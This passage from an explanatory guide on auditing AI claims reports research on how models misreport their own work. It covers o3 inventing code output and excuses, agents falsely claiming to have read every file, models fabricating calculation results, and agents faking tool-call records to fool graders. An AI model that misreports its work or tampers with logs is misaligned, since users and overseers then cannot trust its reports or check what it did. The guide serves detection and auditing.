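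Another conversation began with a request for a random prime number. For each stage of the conversation, the table shows whether comparing o3's statements would have exposed the false claim.

| User | o3 | Would consistency alone expose the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a random prime number | Gives a long number | No, because there is nothing to compare |
| Questions whether it is prime | Claims overwhelming statistical evidence that it is | No, the statements agree |
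| Presses further | Claims to have tested it with SymPy, a Python library, and shows the program's output with performance figures | No, this only adds detail |
| Points out that the number is divisible by 3 | Says it typed the number incorrectly | No, this corrects the number but keeps the claim about running code |
| Continues to press | Says it lost the real prime through a clipboard glitch and has closed the interpreter | Hardly, because a typing error and a clipboard glitch are different explanations, but both allow for a real program |

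The user found the error by arithmetic. A number is divisible by 3 if its digits add up to a multiple of 3, which anyone can check without the model. This showed that the number was not prime, but not whether o3 had run a program, as it claimed. Questioning o3 never disproved that claim, and by the end o3 had also given a reason why nobody could see the original result. We know the claim was false because o3 had no code tool.

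Repeating the request in a fresh session would not have helped much either, because the user had asked for a random number and two different answers would not conflict. Asking whether the model can run code would have been more useful, since a "no" would contradict the story about SymPy.

The Transluce researchers suggest that this happens partly because OpenAI's software removes a reasoning model's earlier reasoning before each new answer, so the model has to produce a plausible account of work it can no longer see. They also found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed more often than its GPT models to have used a code tool.

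### Comparing the files an agent opened with its report

Agents have tools, so the auditor has to check whether they used them as they claim. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five tasks, each requiring a review of 100 to 519 files. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of 240 mathematical proofs. Each prompt asked for a short report and a statement of how the agent had scoped its review. For every task, the files fit within the context window of each of the eight commercial models.

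A program then compared the report with the agent's tool results. For each file, it listed the lines that appeared in no other file. The file counted as touched if at least one of these lines appeared in a tool result, but not if only its name did. The test is generous because an agent that sees one line of a long file gets credit for the whole file.

If an agent had not touched every file, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.8) read its final message and report alongside the list of untouched files. It chose one of three verdicts:

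- **Admission:** the agent disclosed that its review was incomplete.
- **Omission:** the agent neither disclosed the gap nor explicitly claimed to have read everything.
- **Overclaim:** the agent falsely claimed to have read files in full.

Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims misleading. The last column below follows from their counts.

| Model | All files touched | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Misleading, as a share of incomplete runs |
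|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% | 75.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% | 85.0% |
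| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 40% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 10% | 15% | 42% | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% | 82.5% |
| All 1,140 runs | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% | 80.4% |

Each model completed 100 runs except Gemini, which refused the three tasks involving code and completed 40. Agents claimed a full review 775 times, but only 366 agents touched all the files, so at least 409 of those claims, more than half, were false.

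In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. An omission can be harder to notice. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had touched only 136 of them. Compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model. Because the statement was accurate, the agent could repeat it in every later answer without contradicting itself.

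The misleading reports also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, such as a disabled fraud alarm. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

The researchers had the judge repeat each verdict eight times to test its stability. All eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, and most disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or an overclaim. As with any repeated answer, this agreement shows that the judge was consistent but not that it was right. The list of touched files doesn't have this weakness because a fixed program produces it.

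A log that leaves out part of the work can cause a false alarm. Many agents can pass part of a task to subagents, which are additional copies of a model with their own sessions. An auditor who reads only the main agent's log may conclude that no agent opened a file that a subagent had read. Smyth and colleagues therefore combined the records of all the sessions.

In a separate experiment with six Claude and GPT models, they required subagents in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the rest. Requiring subagents reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The reports on incomplete reviews became less likely to mention the gaps, and the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% of runs without subagents to about 31% of runs with them.

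OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI tried to correct this by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These rates come from only five tasks, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. An agent asked to summarise three short files would probably overclaim much less often.

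### Calculations that never ran

A claim about a calculation is easiest to test when the auditor can run the model's program and compare the output with the claim. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with 436 textbook problems on the atmosphere. In the main version of their test, the model had to write a program, the testing software ran it, and the output counted as the answer, whatever the model wrote around it.

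Some models added results that they claimed to have obtained by running the program, although they could not run anything. The researchers searched the stored responses of eight model configurations, each of which had answered both with a program and in ordinary prose, for wording that presented a computation as already run. The search flagged 26 responses. Two automated annotators and then two experts reviewed them and confirmed 10 as fabricated.

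The 10 cases covered eight combinations of model and problem, because two fabrications each appeared identically in two runs. Eight of the cases came from ClimateGPT, an older pair of models adapted for climate questions, and two came from Qwen3.6 27B. The search found none in the leading commercial models.

Ten is a lower bound. A search for particular wording misses any fabrication that the model phrases differently. Ran and colleagues left out the models' reasoning, where other false claims may appear. The experts checked only responses that had passed the automated stages, so they could remove false alarms but not recover missed cases. The count also excludes cases in which a model performed a calculation but misdescribed the method. Dividing 10 by the total of about 21,000 responses (three runs of 436 problems in two formats with eight configurations) would not give a meaningful rate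 of fabrication.

In one case, ClimateGPT 70B wrote out two separate checks of its program, and both gave 0.05. When the researchers ran the program, it returned 0.2333, and the correct answer was 1.29. An auditor who compared the two checks would have found that they agreed, even though the model had invented both results.

In another case, the same model claimed that a grading program had returned 1,500,000. The model's own code returned 0.000005, which was correct, so the answer passed the test, but the model never ran the check it claimed. Qwen3.6's invented output matched the real output for the first six digits, so an auditor would have had no reason to doubt it without running the code.

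Ran and colleagues also found an example in an earlier benchmark, where a model described running code and reported three results. The first was 3.87, but the code it had written would have given about 4.63. The reported numbers matched the correct option in a multiple-choice question, so the benchmark marked the answer as right.

Stronger models also had the milder problem of naming one method and using another. One question about smoke from a chimney required the Turner coefficients. In 23 responses, the models used the Briggs coefficients instead, and mislabelled them as Turner's in 21 of these. Several models asked which coefficients they had used could therefore agree on a false answer. The equations in the responses showed the error, so an auditor should ask for the formula as well as the name of the method.

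### Checking a paper against its code

An agent that writes a whole research paper makes many claims about data and methods. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 projects from AutoSOTA, a system that carries out machine-learning research. Each project was meant to include a report, code and results, but 92 lacked something necessary, most often a dataset or a trained model. The researchers treated these as impossible to verify, not as false, and audited the other 96.

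They compared each report with its code and then tried to reproduce the results. In 28 projects, the code conflicted with the report in at least one way. The most common problem, found in 10 projects, was a method that differed substantially from the one described. In seven projects, information from the test data leaked into training or tuning. Only one had results written directly into the code, and none had an invented dataset.

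The reported results could be reproduced in 33 projects. In eight of these, the code did not match the report, so merely rerunning it would not have revealed the false description of the method. One report in the collection credited an improvement to a particular way of adding features to the data, but its code used a different technique and still ran without trouble.

A failed rerun is just as easy to misread. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but the rerun gave 30.66 because a file that should have held a trained model contained a web page, so only part of the procedure could run. Shen and colleagues recorded this result as blocked. An auditor should also record a result as blocked when a missing file or an old software version prevents a fair test.

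They also built ReAgent, a program that automates both checks. It extracts the claims from the report, finds the code for each one, and selects what to run. The table compares how well three tools, all using GPT-5.4, detected conflicts between report and code. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Tool | Conflicting projects caught, of 28 | Consistent projects flagged, of 68 |
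|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent | 19 | 47 |
| An adapted auditor for AI research systems | 28 | 66 |

The adapted auditor caught every conflict by flagging almost everything. Even with ReAgent, 16 of 39 flags were wrong. Such tools are therefore mainly useful for showing where to look, and a person still has to read the code behind each flag.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can go wrong when an agent reproduces an experiment with limited computing power. The agent may use a smaller dataset or shorten the training without disclosing the change. It may also replace a model that fails to run with a lookup rule that already contains the answer. In each case the program finishes without an error and prints believable numbers.

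Their system writes down the required data, components and comparisons before the agent starts. It later checks the code against this list and applies a numerical test. Let $m_t$ be the new result for the method under study and $m_b$ the new result for the baseline, an existing method used for comparison. If $m_t^*$ and $m_b^*$ are the values in the original paper, the test requires

$$\text{sign}(m_t - m_b) = \text{sign}(m_t^* - m_b^*) \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{|m_t - m_t^*|}{|m_t^*|} \le \epsilon$$

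where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose a paper reports 80% accuracy against 75% for the baseline, and the tolerance is 5%. New results of 79% and 76% pass. Results of 79% and 81% fail, even though 79% is close to the original figure, because the method no longer beats the baseline. An auditor can borrow the idea of listing the requirements first, since it is harder to overlook a missing step when it is already on a list.

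### Asking the question again with only the cited passage

Many claims about data concern a document that the user has supplied, including private files that no database covers. The model answers a question about the document and cites the passage the answer came from. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) propose testing the citation by removing everything except the cited passage, asking the same question again, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

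If $L(T, Q)$ is the model's answer to question $Q$ from the full text $T$, a passage $P$ passes when

$$L(P, Q) \equiv L(T, Q)$$

where $\equiv$ means that the two answers are equivalent, even if the wording differs. Lin and colleagues call such a passage verifiable provenance. The full text would always pass if the model answered consistently, but it would save the reader no work. They therefore look for a minimal passage, from which removing any sentence would change the answer.

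They first gave three models a question, its answer and the document with its sentences numbered, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Across five sets of 500 questions, the sentences GPT-4o chose reproduced the answer in 74% of cases, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are older models, and newer ones may choose better.

A cited passage can look relevant without being enough to support the answer. Suppose a police report states on page 20 that "the officer used a baton" but gives the officer's name only on page 3. A model asked who used force may cite the sentence on page 20, which describes the right event but doesn't name the officer. The model chose its sentences after it had the answer, so it may have picked them because they looked relevant, not because the answer depended on them.

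Finding a passage that passes takes many attempts because a document with $n$ sentences has $2^n$ possible selections of sentences. Removing one sentence at a time from research papers averaging 9,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the original question. Lin and colleagues developed faster search methods that cost about as much as answering the original question.

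An auditor can apply the basic test by hand by pasting the question and the cited passage into a fresh session. If the answer changes, the auditor has to read more of the document. If it stays the same, the passage is enough for this model to give that answer, but the answer may still be wrong. The model may also have learned the answer in training, in which case it would give the same answer with almost any passage. The auditor can check for this by asking the question once with no passage.

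### Training a model to confess

The methods above compare a model's statements with outside evidence. OpenAI has also tried to make the model's own account more reliable. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its normal answer with a second text that discloses whether it complied with its instructions. OpenAI rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation did not reduce the reward for the main answer.

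In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had nothing to confess. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations (4.4/20). The 4.4% excludes false admissions, in which the model confesses to something it did not do.

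False admissions would make honest work look fabricated. They were common in the smaller censored model that Casademunt and colleagues tested, which had not been specially trained to confess. An auditor should therefore not treat an ordinary chatbot's confession as evidence.

A confession is a single report that the model has learned to give, so it does not show whether the model's answers agree over several rounds. For a claim such as "I opened all 240 files", the auditor should still compare the confession with the log.

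### What logs cannot show

A log can show that a file's contents reached the model, but not that the model took them into account. In tests by Smyth and colleagues, 17.8% of the agents that touched every file had seen less than half of the lines. Even when the tool results included all the lines needed to identify a defect, agents left the defect out of their reports about 17% of the time.

In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a single proof that contained an error. Some of the model's reports approved the proof and restated the faulty step in its correct form, as though the file had contained the standard argument. They also claimed that every step had a justification, although the faulty one had none. A log would show that the model had opened the file, but an auditor would have to compare the report with the file to discover that the model had described a different proof.

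The absence of a tool call is also harder to interpret for some claims than for others. "I ran a Python script" is false if no script ran, but "I calculated the average" may be true without any tool call, because a model can do simple arithmetic in its own text. An auditor can repeat the calculation to check the number, but may not be able to tell whether the model worked it out or guessed it.

Logs can also contain false entries. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, into agents that attacked the computer systems of the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. The agents expected the scoring program to inspect their records and tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An auditor should therefore use a log that the surrounding software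 writes and the model can't edit, and compare it with other traces of the work, such as output files.

Many users of commercial chatbots have no such log. They can ask the model for its code and data file, then run the code themselves. Even if the code produces the result, the model may have written the code only after the user asked for it.

### Has anyone tested questioning on these claims?

The Transluce conversations come closest to a test of repeated questioning on claims about data and methods. They include many conversations besides the one about the prime number, and they show that a model can defend a false claim through several rounds of questioning. But the model had no code tool, so every claim to have run code was false. Without true claims for comparison, the study can't show how often an auditor looking for contradictions would catch false claims or wrongly flag true ones.

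The other studies did not question the models afterwards. Smyth and colleagues chose not to because questions might have tipped off the agents that they were being tested. Ran and colleagues searched finished responses, and Shen and colleagues compared finished reports with code. The accuracy figures for cross-examination and repeated sampling come mostly from factual questions and references, so they may not apply to a claim such as "I ran the regression".

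The runs that Smyth and colleagues recorded would suit a direct test, since the logs already show which agents accessed each file. A researcher could ask each agent the same neutral questions about specific files, then count the contradictions in accurate and inaccurate reports. The agents would have to answer without their tools, because otherwise an agent could answer correctly by opening a file it had not read when it wrote its report.

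## Working out what a result is worth and combining the checks

An auditor who flags a reference because the model named different authors in different sessions still has to work out how likely the reference is to be invented. That depends on how accurate the check is and on how common fabrications are among the claims it covers.

### From a flag to a probability

Let $f$ be the share of claims that are fabricated, $d$ the share of fabrications that the check flags, and $a$ the share of true claims that it flags. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged claim is fabricated, and the probability that a passed one is:

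$$P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{fd}{fd + (1-f)a}$$

$$P(\text{fabricated} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d) + (1-f)(1-a)}$$

The first three columns of this table are assumptions, and the last two follow from them.

| Claims that are fabricated | Fabrications flagged | True claims flagged | Chance that a flagged claim is fabricated | Chance that a passed claim is fabricated |
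|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 15% | 67% | 13% |
| 10% | 40% | 15% | 23% | 7% |

For the first row, the chance that a flagged claim is fabricated is (0.3 × 0.7)/(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.15) = 0.21/0.315 = 67%. In the second row, more than three quarters of the flags are false alarms. Claims that pass are less likely to be fabricated there than in the first row only because fabrications were rarer to begin with. Passing the weaker check lowers the chance of fabrication from 10% to 7%.

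### Where the three numbers come from

The share of references that are fabricated depends mostly on where they came from. It was about 35% for the 2026 models in the biomedical study, but it is far lower in published papers. Badalova and Mayr quote 2025 estimates by Zhao and colleagues that range from 0.21% on bioRxiv, an archive of biology preprints, to 1.91% on SSRN, an archive used mainly by social scientists. With the more accurate check in the table, about 1% of flagged references would actually be fabricated at the bioRxiv rate, and about 8% at the SSRN rate.

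The estimated rate of fabricated references also depends on how they are defined. Badalova and Mayr describe an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references among about 97.1 million in PubMed Central, or 0.004%. Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for the same archive. The *Lancet* audit covered a longer period and counted a reference only if its identifier led to a different work and its title was missing from the major databases. Zhao and colleagues counted the whole rise in unmatched titles.

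The auditor can measure the false alarm rate by running the check on references known to be real, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If the check flags 3 of 20 real references, the best estimate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. In the first row of the table, that range would put the chance that a flagged claim is fabricated between 44% and 90%.

For database lookups, old reference lists can serve as the real references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) treats the share of references through late 2022 that its software could not match as the software's error rate.

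The share of fabrications that a check catches is harder to measure. Titles made up by the auditor are an imperfect test, because a model may be more consistent when describing titles it invented itself, which were plausible enough for it to generate.

### A list of 200 references

If a model supplies 200 references and the assumptions in the first row hold, 60 are fabricated and 140 are real. The consistency check flags 42 of the fabrications and 21 of the real works, 63 in all. It passes the other 137, of which 18 are fabricated.

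The auditor could look up only the 63 flagged references or all 200. Assume that the database has no match for 95% of fabrications and 10% of real works, and that the two checks make their errors independently.

| | Look up the 63 flagged | Look up all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications with no match | 40 | 57 |
| Real works with no match | 2 | 14 |
| Fabrications missed | 20 | 3 |

Looking up only the flagged references saves 137 lookups but misses 17 more fabrications than looking up every reference. Looking up every reference leaves 71 unmatched references to search for by hand instead of 42. The 29 extra searches would find those 17 fabrications, which seems worth the effort.

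The consistency result is still useful after a full lookup, because it shows which references to examine first:

| Database | Consistency check | Fabricated | Real | Chance of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | Flagged | 40 | 2 | 95% |
| No match | Passed | 17 | 12 | 59% |
| Match | Flagged | 2 | 19 | 10% |
| Match | Passed | 1 | 107 | 1% |

A reference with no matching record is still more likely to be fabricated than real, even if the model describes it consistently. The auditor shouldn't accept consistency in place of a record.

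The 10% figure is for a careful search, and automatic tools can do much worse. In Badalova and Mayr's test, *CheckIfExist* flagged nearly half of the real references. At that rate it would flag about 67 of the 140 real works here instead of 14.

### Why the two checks can fail together

An obscure real work can fail both checks, because models recall such works poorly and databases often lack them. Suppose 20 of the 140 real works are obscure. The consistency check flags 12 of these, and the database lacks 10. Among the other 120, the check flags 9 and the database lacks 4. The check still flags 21 real works in total and the database still lacks 14, but about 6 real works now fail both checks instead of 2. The chance that a reference failing both is fabricated drops from 95% to 86%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the size of the real effect would depend on the subject.

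A fabricated source can also pass both checks for the same reason. For example, if an invented title resembles that of a famous book, the model may always credit it to that book's authors, and a lookup that accepts approximate titles may match it to the same book.

Flags within one document can also be related. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) searched conference papers for invented references. It reports that parsing failures and strict matching rules cause some false flags but seldom affect several references in a row. A run of flags is therefore more suspicious than a single one. But most of the papers with invented references contained only a few, so a single flag still needs checking.

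### What the checks cost

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's web-search tools both cost $10 per 1,000 searches in tests run in August 2026. At that price, one search for each of the 200 references would cost $2, and searching only for the 63 flagged ones would cost 63 cents. The price excludes the text that the model reads and writes.

The cost of repeated questions depends on their length. If the auditor asks about $n$ references in $k$ sessions each, the total is

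$$C = nk(t_{\text{in}}p_{\text{in}} + t_{\text{out}}p_{\text{out}})$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens per call and $p$ the price per token, for input and output. Assume 100 input tokens at $5 per million and 50 output tokens at $25 per million. Asking about 200 references in five sessions each would then cost $1.75. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, at the same output price, the total would be about $52.

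Checking long answers costs more. In the 2025 test by Goel and colleagues, checking one answer from Claude Sonnet 4 cost 28 cents with SelfCheckGPT and 8 cents with the cheapest of their own methods. At those rates, checking 200 answers would cost about $56 or $16.

Repeating a check more than a few times may add little. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a system that checks whether proposals put to a vote in online organisations match the code they would run. One pass by the model cost 1.6 cents at GPT-4o prices and caught 93.2% of the malicious proposals. Three passes caught 97.7%, and five or seven caught no more. The task was different, so this result doesn't show how many sessions to run for an author question.

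At these prices, screening references by questioning the model saves little or no money, because the questions can cost as much as the searches they replace. A person's time matters more than the fees. At five minutes per reference, searching by hand for 42 unmatched references would take three and a half hours, and searching for 71 would take about six.

### The checks side by side

| Check | What it tests | Access needed | Main cost | What it misses | False alarms |
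|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More questions in the same conversation | Whether later statements fit earlier ones | The chat | A few messages and a careful reading | False claims that the model repeats or defends | True answers that the model withdraws under pressure |
| The same question in fresh sessions | Whether the model's answers vary | A chat window, or the programming interface for long lists | Several model calls per claim | Self-consistent errors | Real works that the model remembers poorly |
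| Existence check | Whether the source exists as described | A title or identifier, and a database | Seconds per reference, and minutes for each unmatched one | Real sources that don't support the claim | Unindexed works and misread references |
| Support check | Whether the source says what the model attributes to it | The full text | Minutes per claim | Errors in the source itself | Support that the reader overlooks |
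| Execution log, code and rerun | Whether the model did the work it describes | Records made by the surrounding software, and the files | Minutes to hours | Material that the model opened but ignored | Work missing from the log |

### Systems that decide when to verify

Developers have built systems that verify only some answers. *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses a model's consistency to decide which ones. The program collects ten answers to a question and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the answer if there is very little disagreement and flags it if there is a lot. If the disagreement falls in between, the program collects ten answers from a second model, the verifier, and compares them with the first model's.

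If the program sends a share $p$ of the questions to a verifier with $N_v$ weights, and the first model has $N_t$ weights, the extra computation is about $pN_v/N_t$ times that of the consistency check alone. If the first model has 7 billion weights and the verifier has 70 billion, sending every question to the verifier would add about ten times the original computation.

Xue and colleagues tested the method on three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the largest average gain in AUROC was 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the question set. Keeping 95% of that gain required sending 72% to 86.5% of the questions to the verifier, while sending 39.5% to 48.5% kept 70% of it. The models are old, and the program needed questions with known answers to set its thresholds.

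For an audit, the program's main weakness is that it accepts the most consistent answers without a second check, including the self-consistent errors that most need checking. Under a similar rule, 18 fabrications in the list of 200 references would never be looked up.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals. The first is how strongly the model's word probabilities favour "true" over "false". The second is how much the model's explanations of a claim conflict when it is asked to assume first that the claim is true, then that it is false. A model that has learned Australia's capital should name Canberra both times, even if the claim is that the capital is Sydney.

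If both signals are strong, the program answers without searching. If only one is weak, it runs a targeted search, and if both are weak, it searches repeatedly. Wang and colleagues compared it with *FIRE* (2024), an earlier system in which a model chooses between giving a verdict and searching again. On claims that require several linked facts, the new program's F1 score for false claims was 0.76 with GPT-4o, against 0.66 for FIRE. On scientific claims with the small model Mistral 7B, it scored lower than FIRE, 0.53 against 0.57. They don't report how many searches the program saved.

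There is some evidence against searching for everything. When FIRE's developers forced it to search at least once or twice per claim, its cost rose but its accuracy did not improve. They suggest this was because most of the claims were straightforward, which is less likely to be true of a list of references in which a third are invented.

Letting the model decide whether to search also leads to errors. Kale gave four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 288 questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained. The models could search up to twice but didn't have to. They skipped the search in 6% to 12.5% of cases and got every one of those answers wrong.

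On 783 questions about older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for 681 and answered the other 102 (13%) without searching. Searching corrected 295 wrong answers and made 33 right answers wrong. About 22 of the 102 answers given without searching, or about a fifth, were wrong.

On the 288 newer questions, a program that always ran a Google search and gave the model a summary of the top two results did better than the built-in search tools. GPT-5 answered 91% correctly with the program and 71% with its built-in search. The two systems differed in several ways, so always searching may not explain the whole gap. Still, an auditor should run the searches rather than leave it to the model to choose when to check.

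Kale also found that the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy less well when search was available. An auditor who uses confidence to choose what to check should ask for it with search switched off.

Selective checking is more useful when the check itself can introduce errors. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), a program verified only 3.0% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems, which used 91.2% fewer verification tokens than checking every answer. Accuracy was also 1.06 percentage points higher, because the model sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one while checking it. A database lookup doesn't change the reference, so auditors have less reason to avoid unnecessary lookups.

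### Choosing a check

Let $p$ be the chance that a claim is false, $L$ the cost of letting a false claim through, and $c$ the cost of another check. If that check would catch nearly every false claim, it is worth doing when

$$pL > c$$

For a reference with a 13% chance of being fabricated, a one-cent search is worthwhile if an error would cost more than about 8 cents. Five minutes of checking by a person is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 38 minutes. A mistake in a private reading list may waste less time than that, but an invented case in a court filing does far more harm.

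The auditor should first decide what kind of claim the model has made, then choose a check according to the harm an error could do.

| Kind of claim | Error easy to put right | Error could do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Published source | Look up the title and identifier | Also compare the authors and read the passage behind each statement |
| Web page | Open the address | Read the page and save a copy |
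| Public dataset | Confirm that the named version exists | Download the file and find or recalculate the figure |
| Private file | Ask the holder whether it exists | Read the file |
| Calculation or other action | Repeat the calculation if it is short | Check the log, code and data, then rerun the code |

Questioning the model is most useful when no outside record is available, or when the auditor needs to decide which of many claims to check first. If no outside check is possible and an error could do serious harm, the user should leave the claim out, however consistent the model's answers are.

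An auditor who doesn't have time to look up every reference should look up the flagged ones and a random sample of those that passed. In the list of 200, a sample of 30 passed references would contain about four fabrications on average. Finding none would suggest that the check works better than assumed, but up to about 10% of the passed references could still be fabricated.

The auditor should have positive evidence as well as a failed search before calling a reference fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no corresponding publication and some of its details are verifiably fabricated. A reference that lacks authors or a venue doesn't count if the rest is correct and the work can be identified. This rule protects real authors and obscure works, but it leaves some invented references unlabelled, so the auditor needs a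 category for references that remain unverified.

### What the audit report should record

The report should give enough detail for another person to repeat the audit. It should include the model's exact claims, the model version, the date, the temperature, and whether memory and search were on. It should also include every question and answer, the number of sessions, and the rule for deciding whether two answers agreed. For outside checks, it should list the databases, search terms and files used, with dates.

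The auditor should report the results for existence, support and procedure separately, and mark any check that could not be completed. An auditor who gives a probability of fabrication should also state the assumed share of fabricated sources and the check's error rates, and explain where those figures came from.

An entry for an apparently invented reference might read: "The title was not found in Crossref, OpenAlex or the national library catalogue on 7 October 2026. Five fresh sessions gave four different author lists. The DOI leads to an unrelated article. The support check was not possible. The reference is probably fabricated." A reader who later finds the work in a university archive can see which part of the entry to correct.
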